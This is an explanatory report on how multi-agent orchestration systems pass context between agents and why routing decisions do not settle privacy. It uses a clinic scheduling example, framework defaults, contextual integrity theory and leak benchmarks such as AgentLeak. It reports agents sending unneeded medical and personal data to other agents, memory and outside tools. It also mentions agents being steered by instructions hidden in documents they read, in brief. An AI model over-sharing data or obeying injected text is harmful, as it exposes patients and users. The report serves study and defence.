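# Why agent orchestration needs a separate check on what agents tell one another

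## What does an orchestrator pass from one agent to another?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, keep memory and take several steps towards a goal. One agent is enough for many jobs, but for bigger ones developers often divide the work among several agents and add an orchestrator. The orchestrator is an agent or an ordinary program that splits the task, assigns each part to a worker agent and combines the results. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a lender that handles loan applications this way. A planning component divides each application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening. Specialist agents do these tasks, and a shared store holds the applicant's records and the progress made so far.

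A language model does not remember earlier calls. Each time it acts, it works from the text and data that the surrounding software has given it, which are called its context. The context window is the most that a model can take in at once, and Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* notes that answers can get worse well before an agent reaches that limit.

A worker agent starts with only the context it receives in the hand-off, when one agent passes work and context to another. It may then fetch more through its tools. Every hand-off involves routing, which is deciding which agent gets the task. It also involves selecting what context to pass on, even if nobody does so consciously.

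### A patient moves an appointment

For example, a clinic might let patients move an appointment by chat. Its orchestrator holds eight fields about the patient: name, phone number, available times, appointment type, diagnosis, medication, insurance number and unpaid balance. It has three workers. The scheduler searches the calendar and books slots. The insurance checker finds out whether the patient's plan covers the visit. The notifier sends text messages through an outside company, so anything in those messages leaves the clinic.

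A patient writes to ask whether she can move Thursday's appointment to next week, preferably to an afternoon, because her new tablets make her drowsy in the mornings. The orchestrator looks up her record with a tool call and now has the eight fields in its context, along with her remark about the tablets. It decides that the change requires finding a slot, checking her insurance and sending a confirmation. It gives the scheduler her name, the appointment type and her available times, and the scheduler books Tuesday at three and reports back. It gives the insurance checker her name, her insurance number, the appointment type and the new date, and the checker confirms that the plan pays. It gives the notifier her phone number and a message with her name and the new time, and the notifier passes both to the messaging company. The orchestrator then tells the patient that the appointment has moved.

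In this idealized version, no worker needs the diagnosis, the medication or the unpaid balance, and none receives them. Over-sharing means passing an agent data that its task does not require or that it should not have. Whether a real system would avoid over-sharing here depends a good deal on how it builds its hand-offs.

### How the data travels

The crudest method is to forward the conversation, so that the next agent receives everything so far and carries on. Docker's *Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a "handoff" and contrasts it with "delegation", where a worker gets a clean task description and control later returns to the parent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the distinction on who owns the conversation. Either a specialist takes it over, or a manager keeps it and calls specialists as tools. Both arrangements are hand-offs in the wider sense, because work and context pass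 from one agent to another.

When a developer sets up a system to forward the conversation, they make that choice once. From then on, the next agent receives everything that has accumulated, without anyone selecting the content item by item. At the clinic, the scheduler would read about the tablets. If the history includes the results of tool calls, the scheduler would also read the whole record.

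Alternatively, a model writes something shorter for the recipient, either a summary of what has happened or a description of the task. That model chooses what to include, within its instructions. The clinic's orchestrator might ask only for an afternoon slot next week, or it might add that the patient needs afternoons because of her medication. The longer briefing is arguably better, but it also discloses that she takes medication. Summaries lose details too. Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* describes "context collapse", in which one agent summarises its analysis for a second, the second summarises that summary for a third, and the third starts work without the details that mattered.

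The developer can instead define a form for the model to fill in. A hand-off to the scheduler has fields for a name, an appointment type and a list of times. This keeps the insurance number from the scheduler as long as the form has no free-text "notes" field, where the model could again write a summary. Well-made forms are the most obvious alternative to a separate check on each release of data.

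When agents share a memory, they do not address messages to one another. At Slack, a team of agents investigates security alerts. A Director orchestrates, Experts gather evidence and a Critic reviews what they found. The Director keeps a journal of decisions, observations, findings, open questions, actions and hypotheses, and every agent receives the current journal in its prompt. Slack carries no message history from one agent's run to the next apart from the journal and two documents that the Critic produces, a scored review and a timeline. The Director chooses what goes into the journal but not who receives it, because the developers set it to go to every agent. A note that concerns one Expert therefore reaches all of them.

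Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026), an account of a customer project, describes a leaner variant of shared memory. The orchestrator sends a worker only the user's query and an identifier, which the worker uses to read the conversation from a common database. Anyone who inspected only the messages would see the query and the identifier but miss most of the data, which passes through the database.

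Data also flows back to the orchestrator. The worker writes its result, and the developer decides how much of the worker's history to send with it. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, used to offer a setting for returning either the worker's full history or only its last message. The company no longer maintains the package that had this setting, so developers now make the same choice in their own code, as described in LangChain's *Migrate from langgraph-supervisor*.

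Workers also send information back to the orchestrator, which is easy to overlook. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a programming session in which four worker agents were changing parts of one codebase. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, Garg agreed, and the tool fetched a worker's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, when a line or two would have been enough. Then it happened again. The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. Garg was worried about attention, but the mechanism matters just as much for private data, because the orchestrator still has whatever one worker returned when it briefs the next. If the clinic's insurance checker returns the patient's whole policy file instead of a yes, the orchestrator has that file in its context when it writes to the notifier.

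### Defaults in current frameworks

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents in code, an agent that receives a handoff can read the whole conversation from the beginning, according to OpenAI's guide, *Handoffs*. A developer who wants to pass on less can attach an input filter, a function that takes the history and returns a new version of it. The code reference, also called *Handoffs*, lists what the function receives: the input from before the run began, the items that the agents produced before the current turn, and the new items from that turn, including the call that triggered the handoff. The function may change any of it. OpenAI supplies some ready-made filters, one of which removes tool calls from the history. At the clinic, that filter would presumably hide the record lookup from the notifier. It would leave the remark about the tablets, which is in an ordinary message.

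The same SDK has a setting, input_type, that lets a developer require certain fields at a handoff. OpenAI's example is a handoff to an escalation agent that must include a reason. The SDK checks the fields and gives them to a function that the developer wrote, but the next agent still receives the full history unless a filter cuts it. A clinic that defined a three-field handoff to its scheduler without a filter would still pass on the whole conversation, with three fields added.

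OpenAI has changed the default at least once. Version 0.6.0 of the SDK folded the earlier transcript into a single summary message. Version 0.7.0 turned that behaviour off unless the developer enables it, according to the release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*.

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a newer feature still in beta, lets a root agent decide when to create subagents and how much of its own context each one inherits, which it sets with a parameter called fork_turns. OpenAI injects the instructions that give the root agent control of this parameter, and developers can add instructions but cannot edit or remove OpenAI's. Subagents have the same tools as the root, can create further subagents with no fixed limit on depth, and send their final answers directly to their parent. Messages between agents appear encrypted in the output, with the author and recipient marked, so a developer can trace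 who wrote to whom but cannot read the messages to check them.

Microsoft's Agent Framework has a handoff mode with no orchestrator, in which each agent can pass the conversation to another. Whenever an agent responds, it broadcasts the user and agent messages to all the other participants, including any that never take a turn. Developers can restrict which agent may hand over to which, but Microsoft says these rules "only govern which agents can take over the conversation next". Forbidding a transfer to the notifier would not stop the notifier from receiving the messages.

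One useful exception is that Microsoft's framework does not broadcast tool-related content. At the clinic, the diagnosis would stay with the agent that looked it up until that agent mentioned it in a message, but the remark about the tablets would reach the notifier immediately. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) lists the shared transcript as one reason to choose this mode, and recommends the mode where each agent should see the whole conversation. For other cases, Microsoft offers the arrangement in which a primary agent calls the others as tools and may give them only what is relevant.

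Developers have to do more themselves in LangGraph. For transfers between separate agents, LangChain's *Handoffs* requires them to decide explicitly which messages to pass. Its sample code passes only two: the message that triggered the transfer and a short acknowledgement. LangChain advises most developers to use a simpler design, in which a single agent changes its instructions and tools from stage to stage and the message history carries over automatically. In the basic pattern in LangChain's *Subagents*, an orchestrator calls workers as tools and writes a query for each one. The worker sees that query in an otherwise fresh context and returns its last message. Developers can put any code in the function that wraps the worker, so they can also send the full history, a filtered part of it, or results from earlier steps.

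Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) assembles each agent's context through a chain of processing steps. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* describes the chain as a natural place to insert custom filters. Agents can also write to a session state, a form of shared memory that Google's *Build Multi-Agent Systems with ADK* teaches developers to use. A simpler setting, include_contents, controls how much history an agent gets. Its values are "default" and "none", according to Context7's *adk python*, a copy of ADK documentation.

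That switch may not stop an earlier agent's output from reaching the next agent. A developer asked on Google's forum, *Is there a configuration to prevent ADK from sending previous agent output*? The developer was running agents in sequence and wanted the later one to receive only a chosen piece of data, such as a summary. ADK inserted the summary but also appended the previous agent's entire output. Setting the switch to "none" removed only the user's initial message. This is one person's report about one kind of workflow, and other versions may behave differently.

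The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents that may belong to different teams or companies. An A2A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file or structured data, and it can carry an identifier that ties it to a conversation. The sender decides what the parts contain. In a sample message from Microsoft's account of its project, the user asks to hear more about option 4 in a list of laptops. The message also includes the earlier conversation, the results of a previous search, and the user's location, preferred language and postal code. The laptop agent may need the postal code to work out a delivery date, but the format accepts it whether or not the agent needs it. Adimulam and colleagues credit A2A with cryptographic signing and routing by role, which help to establish that a message is genuine and goes to the right kind of recipient, but the message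 can still contain the wrong data.

### What the defaults are for

Most of these designs choose what to pass based on what makes agents work well. LangChain's advice on context lists what each choice affects, and the entry for a worker's input reads "Subagent performance". It advises against passing a full history at a transfer because irrelevant reasoning may confuse the recipient and extra tokens cost money. It also recommends using workers to reduce "context bloat", since the main agent then receives one result instead of dozens of tool calls. OpenAI gives each subagent a bounded task to reduce interference between unrelated lines of work. Slack's engineers add that an agent that sees too much of other agents' reasoning becomes prone to confirmation bias. Garg goes furthest, arguing that a worker agent is valuable chiefly for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context, though he says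 he bases this belief on one incident and has no proper measurements.

Microsoft defends the opposite default on the same grounds. It broadcasts every response to every agent so that none has to rely on repeated summaries, which lose detail. The people who pass everything and the people who pass very little are both arguing about task quality, and they hardly consider who ought to see the data.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, turn this way of thinking into an optimisation problem. They define a context policy, P, as the rule that turns all the information in a system so far into what a model actually sees, including what agents share with one another. Their program, ContextEvo, studies records of past runs, looks for failures that came from the handling of context, and rewrites the policy. It searches for

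P* = arg max E[R(τ)],

that is, the policy with the highest expected task reward R over runs τ of the system. It works, too. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two rounds of revision raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, from 64.6% to 71.7%. ContextEvo sorts failures by whether the information was missing, degraded, buried or polluted. It has no category for information that reached an agent which should not have had it. The revisions do have to respect fixed safety constraints, but disclosure is no part of the quantity that the search maximises.

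Trimming for performance also keeps some private data from spreading, but it often leaves in data that privacy would require removing. The clinic's eight fields fit on two lines, so dropping any of them would save little space. An unneeded insurance number is unlikely to confuse a scheduler, and a good summary would usually keep a diagnosis because it is a salient fact.

Some developers do set out to limit what agents see. *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, published by Microsoft's Foundry team in October 2026, describes business assistants whose workers draw on confidential knowledge that may shape an answer but must not be disclosed directly. The A2A project made "security isolation" a hard requirement because not every agent should see the full conversation. Partly for that reason, the team rejected a shared database, where access rules apply to the whole store and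 cannot easily separate one sentence from the next. Instead, the orchestrator put selected context into each message and summarised the conversation after every ten turns, so the workers never saw the raw history. This lets Microsoft keep sensitive material out of the messages, but the job falls to the orchestrator, which also plans the work, writes the summaries and depends on well-briefed workers for a good result.

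## Why does choosing the right agent not settle what it may be told?

An orchestrator gives a booking to the scheduler because the scheduler can search the calendar, whoever the patient is. Letting the scheduler see this patient's diagnosis requires a separate release decision, which settles whether a given item of data may go to a given agent for a given task. An orchestrator can choose the right agent and still send it the wrong data, just as a doctor can refer a patient to the right specialist but enclose the wrong test results.

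People who design these systems already separate some of these decisions. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workflow through four design choices. A control graph lists the permitted hand-offs, a message graph specifies who receives each output, a routing rule picks the next step from the run so far and the remaining budget, and a state contract specifies who may change shared work. The message graph comes closest to a release decision, but it covers only whole outputs. If it links the orchestrator to the notifier, the notifier receives the orchestrator's message regardless of what it contains.

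### What a release depends on

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) gives the most useful account of what makes a release of information acceptable. Nissenbaum wanted to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television, which was hard to fault under prominent theories of privacy because it records what people do in plain view. Under her theory, contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from. A patient who describes a symptom to her doctor expects the nurse to hear of it, and perhaps the insurer, but not her employer.

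Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such a norm with five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may move. Consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale are all transmission principles. In Nissenbaum's example from HIPAA, the US law on health information, a clinic may disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved it beforehand. The patient is both the subject and the recipient, but the release still depends on a condition the patient does not control.

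Routing fixes the recipient of a message and leaves the other four parameters open. When the clinic's orchestrator sends the notifier a new appointment time, the subject is the patient, the sender is the orchestrator, the recipient is the notifier together with the messaging company it uses, the information is a name and a time, and the patient has agreed to text reminders. Adding the diagnosis would make the release wrong, but naming her treatment may be fine if she has asked for reminders that include it. If a mother is moving her adult daughter's appointment, the subject is the daughter, not the person in the chat, and a confirmation to the mother's phone may reveal something the daughter has not told her.

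A list of sensitive fields is not enough to settle what an agent may be told, because ordinary information can also be out of place in a given task. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. On average, the agents leaked credit-card information at a rate of 17.1% and US social security numbers at 29.4%, but personal preferences at 84.7% and booking details, which make up much of what a clinic's scheduler handles, at 76.5%. One plausible reading is that the models go by the type of information even without a list, guarding what looks secret in every task but missing ordinary information that does not belong in the current one.

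In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) turned part of the theory into formal logic, so that a computer could check a flow against a norm. They contrast it with role-based access control, a common arrangement that attaches permissions to roles, so that any receptionist may open the calendar. Their norms also cover whom the information is about, how it travels, and what the people involved did before or must do afterwards. A positive norm allows a transmission and a negative norm forbids one. The clinic might have a positive norm that lets the notifier receive appointment times once the patient has agreed to reminders, and a negative norm against sending a diagnosis to any outside company. The logic can express many of the privacy notions in HIPAA and in US laws on children's and financial data.

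However, somebody has to supply the norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that Barth and colleagues took theirs from legislation and treated them as an input, while later researchers surveyed people about which flows they find acceptable. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, arguing that they usually reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since some norms survive because they suit the powerful. There is also no long-standing custom about what a scheduling program may tell a notification program. The nearest precedent is human staff, and it may not fit. For practices without a clear precedent, Nissenbaum suggests mapping the flow by its five parameters, then judging it by the interests it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting, which in a clinic include getting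 patients to speak frankly to their doctors.

### Twenty-four decisions at the clinic

When the patient asks to move her appointment, the orchestrator makes three routing choices, one for each worker. Deciding what to release takes 24 choices, because each of the eight fields in her record could go to any of the three workers. The table marks the releases the task calls for.

| Field | Scheduler | Insurance checker | Notifier |
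|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone number | No | No | Yes |
| Available times | Yes | No | No |
| Appointment type | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis | No | No | No |
| Medication | No | No | No |
| Insurance number | No | Yes | No |
| Unpaid balance | No | No | No |

Eight of the 24 releases are legitimate. An orchestrator that sends the full record to every worker makes the same three routing choices as one that sends only those eight items, but it gets 16 releases wrong. The three choices are compatible with 2²⁴ ways of filling in the table, nearly 17 million, so knowing that the routing was right tells us almost nothing about the releases. Broadcasting makes over-sharing even harder to avoid. In Microsoft's handoff mode, where every participant receives every message, the clinic could send only the patient's name without over-sharing, because it is the only field with a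 "Yes" in all three columns.

Realistic records are longer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) presents 1,000 test scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The median scenario has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task requires three. Two experts in each domain rated every field on a four-point scale, and a field counted as required if both rated it at least "probably required". Agreement between the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.75 for corporate work to 0.82 for healthcare. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who has to fill in such a table, although the experts worked from a written task and a fixed list of fields.

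Live requests are harder to sort into a table. One difficulty is working out what data a task requires when the task arrives in natural language, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the "semantic boundary problem". The patient's remark that her new tablets make her drowsy in the mornings has no row in the table. It contains information about her available times, which the scheduler needs, and about her medication, which it doesn't need. Cells in the table can also change while the routing stays the same. If her insurer will approve the visit only after seeing the diagnosis, the insurance checker is still the right agent for the job, but it now needs the diagnosis.

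That last case bears on a gap in the theory, whose five parameters do not include what the recipient will do with the information. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add this use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. A release decision for agents includes the task for much the same reason.

The table is simplified. It varies only the type of information and the recipient, and it rests on the assumptions that the patient is the subject, the orchestrator is the sender, and the patient has agreed to whatever the task involves. Nissenbaum allows such simplifications in narrow settings, such as an access system for a single hospital, if the designers keep checking their assumptions. At the clinic, the assumptions fail once one worker writes directly to another, because the orchestrator is no longer the sender.

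The table also applies a test of need, which differs slightly from the test in contextual integrity. It reflects data minimisation, the principle that only data needed for a purpose should be used or shared. Nissenbaum explicitly declines to equate privacy with data minimisation, because her theory contains no presumption against information flowing. In many clinics one receptionist books visits and checks insurance, so giving the scheduler an insurance number might break no healthcare norm, even though the scheduler has no use for it. Conversely, the notifier could write a more helpful reminder, with advice on what to eat beforehand, if it knew the appointment type. But that would send health information through an outside company, which the patient may not have agreed to. A system has to apply both tests to avoid both kinds of over-sharing.

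### Permissions stay behind when data moves

Suppose the clinic's notifier has an account that cannot open patient records. The orchestrator's account can, because the orchestrator must find out what kind of appointment it is moving. It opens the record, and the eight fields enter its context as ordinary text. It then tells the notifier that the visit is now on Tuesday at three and that the reminder should be short because the patient's medication makes her drowsy. The notifier has now learned from a summary something its account could not have read in the database. No database rule was broken, and the access log shows a single read by an account with permission.

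*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains that access control typically works on rows, columns and documents. It checks a request at the source, but not what happens to the data once a permitted reader has it. When the model rewords the data, the copy also becomes harder to trace. For example, a filter that looks for the name of the drug would find nothing in a sentence about drowsiness.

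The same gap appears when an agent uses a tool. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which values it may put into the call, for what purpose, or for which destination. In their example, an agent may use a customer's occupation to route a support request but may not send the occupation to a marketing service. The clinic has to let its notifier use the messaging tool, and that permission covers messages whether or not they contain a diagnosis.

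*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping track of two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The other records where content came from and where it can flow. At the clinic, every step in the authority graph is legitimate. The patient asked the clinic for a change, the clinic runs the orchestrator, and the orchestrator gave the notifier a small job that it is allowed to do. The remark about medication moves through the content graph. In a well-formed system, authority narrows at each delegation, but nothing narrows the content of a briefing unless someone designs a mechanism for it. This is related to the confused deputy problem in security, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

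*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, includes the principle that output from an earlier agent is not proof of authorisation. So the notifier should not conclude that it may use or forward the patient's details merely because the orchestrator sent them.

### Direct, cumulative and transitive disclosure

*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a release between agents can go wrong. The simplest is direct disclosure, where the release is wrong regardless of the recipient's history or later conduct. For example, the orchestrator sends the diagnosis to the notifier, which has no need for it. A correct table, properly enforced, would prevent this.

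Cumulative disclosure happens when information that is harmless alone reveals something when the recipient combines it with what it already knows. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest lets slip at a party that the first person who confessed to him had committed murder. Another guest greets the priest and mentions being the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that this guest is the murderer, which neither remark reveals alone.

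Suppose a different patient comes in every third Tuesday. The scheduler made those bookings and has them stored in memory. The orchestrator then asks it to move a "two-hour infusion". Many chemotherapy drugs are given by infusion into a vein every three weeks, so the two facts together suggest cancer treatment. Some other drugs follow similar schedules, so the guess could be wrong, but even a wrong guess about cancer can harm a patient. The table does not prevent this, because it permits the scheduler to have both the times and the appointment type. Whoever decides what to release to the scheduler has to know what it already holds.

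The orchestrator can avoid most of the problem by sending "two-hour visit". The scheduler still learns how long a slot to find, and "every third Tuesday" now suggests much less. *Say Something Else* (2026) recommends approaching privacy by asking how much information would satisfy the recipient, and it treats generalising a detail as an alternative to withholding it. The same wording would not work for the insurance checker, because plans pay for particular treatments. The scheduler might also need to know that the visit requires a special chair, which would reveal part of the secret. So even where the table has a "Yes", the orchestrator may still have to decide how precise a version each worker should get.

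Transitive disclosure is wrong because of where the data goes next. Suppose the clinic saves a step by letting the scheduler brief the notifier directly. The orchestrator gives the scheduler the appointment type, which the table allows, so the release looks correct at the time. The scheduler then books the slot and passes its notes, including the appointment type, to the notifier, and the messaging company receives a text about an infusion.

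A check on the scheduler's message would catch this as a direct disclosure by the scheduler, provided that such a check exists and recognises the data after rewording. Otherwise, somebody has to work out where the data could go before first releasing it. Wu and colleagues do this with a task graph, a diagram of the agents in a workflow and the planned hand-offs between them, which they also use to define all three kinds of disclosure formally. However, withholding an item from the scheduler to keep it from the notifier may deprive the scheduler of something it needs.

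In their tests, transitive disclosures were the largest group when the agents ran without protection. This result partly reflects the design, because the test workflows have four agents and planned onward routes. A system whose workers report only to the orchestrator could have a different mix. Each test case has 30 items of data and a table of who may receive what. With four agents and the recipient of the final answer, the table has 150 entries, before considering combinations or onward routes.

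### Are the agents one trusted unit?

All of this assumes that passing data from one agent to another counts as disclosure, which a developer could reasonably deny. The clinic's three workers may be a single language model with three sets of instructions, running on one company's servers. When an ordinary program passes a patient's record from one function to another, nobody calls it a breach. On this view, the clinic should check what leaves the system, meaning the text message and the chat reply, and let its agents share whatever helps them do their jobs.

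In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi and colleagues audited healthcare workflows and found a scheduling agent that returned a clean confirmation to the user but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. They count this as a privacy violation, but a developer who regards the agents as one unit would see nothing wrong. El Yagoubi and colleagues reply that keeping outsiders out (confidentiality) differs from limiting what even trusted insiders receive (data minimisation). The distinction is sound, but the developer can still ask why anyone should minimise data inside a single program. *AgentLeak* is also slightly weak on this point. It defines "effective leakage" as unauthorised transmission across a trust boundary, and then counts messages between agents in the same system, although the developer disputes that any trust boundary runs between them.

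Part of the reason is that privacy laws can restrict how an organisation uses data internally. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires an organisation to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the organisation collects, how extensively it processes it, how long it keeps it and who can access it. It applies whether or not the data leaves the organisation. In the United States, HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what a purpose requires. The standard covers internal uses as well as outside disclosures, and a clinic must work out which of its staff need which categories of information.

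Both laws support the claim that internal sharing counts, but neither requires a separate check on every message between agents. Article 25 requires "appropriate" measures, lets an organisation take account of cost, risk and the state of the art, and leaves open how finely to divide a purpose. The clinic can argue that all three workers may draw on a common pool of data because they serve one purpose, "managing appointments", but that argument fails if booking, checking coverage and sending reminders are separate purposes. Even the broad reading would not excuse circulating the unpaid balance, which none of the workers needs. HIPAA's standard does not apply when information goes to a healthcare provider for treatment or when the patient has authorised the release, and its rules about access cover members of the workforce, which a software agent is not. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite both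 laws as requiring organisations to limit internal sharing to what is strictly necessary, which is stricter than either text. Enforcement may be weaker still. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes data minimisation as a core principle of many privacy laws, but one that routine click-to-consent notices tend to override.

Storage is another problem for the developer's view. A function in an ordinary program usually discards a value when it finishes, but agent systems tend to keep their messages so that engineers can find out what went wrong. El Yagoubi and colleagues note that infrastructure providers or attackers may be able to reach these stored messages and memories. If the scheduler's log contains a diagnosis, the clinic has a second copy of part of the medical record, possibly in a monitoring tool that far more people can open. The clinic could reduce this risk considerably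 by encrypting its logs or deleting them quickly, but it would have to do so everywhere agents leave copies.

Unlike functions, agents are also open to influence from outsiders through text. An insurance checker that reads a letter from an insurer may follow instructions hidden in it. The information an attacker can then obtain depends on what the checker has been given. Wu and colleagues assumed in their tests that attackers controlled one or two of the four agents. Without protection, the compromised agents saw an average of 2.9 different items that they should not have received. This figure measures the damage after a takeover rather than the overall risk, because the tests do not estimate how often attackers take over an agent. Still, if a single letter can compromise the checker, it makes sense to give the checker less information.

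Information sometimes passes between companies. The clinic's notifier passes everything to a messaging company, and the A2A protocol exists partly so that agents from different companies can work together. Even when a single company runs all the agents, they may serve people whose data should be kept separate. *PiSAs* (2026) studies systems in which many employees share a set of agents. The agents' messages or shared memory can expose details about one employee to colleagues who have no right to them.

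The developer's view is most convincing for a closed system with one operator, one user, no outside text and no lasting logs. There, an unneeded insurance number in the scheduler's context would do little harm, and privacy work would probably be more useful elsewhere. The clinic, by contrast, serves many patients, its agents read messages and policy files that outsiders wrote, and one of them sends text through another company. If the clinic later replaces its own insurance checker with one the insurer runs, the orchestrator can keep the same routing rule, but someone at the clinic will have to review that column of the table again.

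## How much do agents over-share, and do existing safeguards stop it?

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested five language models for over-sharing on all 1,000 scenarios in *AgentLeak*, where a task typically requires three of 29 sensitive fields. The models were Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as two agents, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. After dropping 21 cases that timed out or left incomplete records, the researchers compared 4,979 pairs of runs.

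Half of the scenarios describe ordinary work, such as booking a follow-up appointment and sorting out the insurance with the billing department. In the other half, an attacker interferes, either by planting text in material the agents read or by controlling a tool or one of the agents. The main results cover three channels data can travel through: the final output to the user, messages between agents, and the agents' shared memory.

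### Detecting a leak

A channel leaks if it contains at least one sensitive field that the task does not require. Let V be all the sensitive fields in a scenario and A the few that the experts allowed. A leak occurs when

sim(v, c) > 0.72 for some field v that is in V but not in A,

where c is the content of the channel and sim measures how closely that content matches the meaning of the field.

Models often reword what they pass on, so El Yagoubi and colleagues look for leaks in three ways. A program searches for unique marker strings that they planted in the records. It also searches for known formats, such as those of social security numbers and diagnosis codes. Then a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, looks for reworded facts from the records.

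The language model finds most of the leaks. On 1,000 labelled test passages, the marker search alone caught 8% of leaks and the two searches together caught 18%. Adding the language model raised that to 93%. An expert also reviewed 100 of the detections from the experiment and agreed that 94 were leaks.

### What leaked, and where

When two agents shared the work, private data leaked through their messages in 68.8% of runs, through their shared memory in 46.7% and through their final output in 27.2%. A single agent doing the same tasks leaked private data in 43.2% of its final outputs. Dividing the work reduced leaks in the final output, but the agents often passed private data to each other.

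It is unclear why the answers improved. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that a coordinator gets a more structured version of the task, which may make its output less wordy, but they did not test a single agent with the same structure. A clinic that cared only about what patients and outside companies see could take the improvement as a reason to use more agents. The researchers count exposure across all channels, and conclude that it rises from 43.2% of runs with a single agent to 68.9% with a pair. This comparison slightly favors the single agent, which has no other agent to write to and was judged only on its final output.

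The differences between models are large:

| Model | Messages leaked | Final output leaked | Output clean, but messages or memory leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% | 59.6% |
| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| All five | 68.8% | 27.2% | 41.7% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the leaks mainly to the architecture rather than the model. Every model leaked more in messages than in outputs, which supports their view. But the model matters too, since switching from Mistral Large to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same architecture would have cut the rate of leaking messages by more than two thirds.

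The 41.7% in the last column is a share of all runs, including those with no violation, although El Yagoubi and colleagues describe it as the share of violations that an audit of final outputs would miss. About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, and 2,076 of these had a clean final output, so an output audit would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would look by far the safest of the five models in such an audit, but it is also the model for which the audit would miss the largest share of leaking runs, 88%, compared with 45% for GPT-4o-mini.

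Some channel leaked in 68.9% of runs and the messages between agents leaked in 68.8%, so only about one run in a thousand leaked without a leak in the messages. These totals imply, though the paper does not discuss it, that someone who read only the messages would have flagged nearly every leaking run, including nearly all those with a leak in the final output.

Healthcare had the widest gap between leaks in internal messages and leaks in the output. Messages leaked in 87.1% of healthcare runs, and in 62.4% of runs the agents over-shared internally while the output was clean. The same thing happened in 24.6% of corporate runs.

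In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents also sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. Although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most careful model in its messages, it did so in 74%, and its logs contained sensitive data in 85%. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a study of tool calls, found an average of 5.9 private items per call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary. Agents included medical details even in queries about travel and money.

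### How far to trust the figures

Attackers made almost no difference to the main results. Messages leaked sensitive data in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one, so the headline figure describes ordinary over-sharing. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations between agents, criticises AgentLeak for measuring whether someone can extract sensitive data rather than whether cooperating agents disclose it inadvertently. This criticism fits AgentLeak's attack scenarios, but the other half of the benchmark has no attacker, and agents leak data about as often there.

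El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four popular toolkits for building agents, without attackers or safeguards. Messages leaked in 28% of runs with MetaGPT, 29% with LangChain, 33% with CrewAI and 35% with AutoGPT. They say these rates are about half the headline figure because that figure includes attacks. But the attack-free runs in the main experiment leaked at 69.3%, so attacks cannot explain the gap. The cause may instead be a difference in the tasks or in how the researchers assembled the agents. The paper gives little basis for choosing between roughly 30% and roughly 70% as the rate for ordinary use.

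The definition of a leak is also strict, since it covers unneeded data passed between two agents of the same company. El Yagoubi and colleagues claim only that each such leak makes a later breach of confidentiality more likely, not that it is itself a breach.

It is harder to tell how they treated the fields that a task does require. Their formula exempts these fields, but their table of definitions describes all the sensitive data in a scenario as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under that rule, the clinic's orchestrator would leak data by giving the scheduler the patient's name. If the scoring followed the table rather than the formula, some of the leaks counted in the 68.8% were disclosures that the task required.

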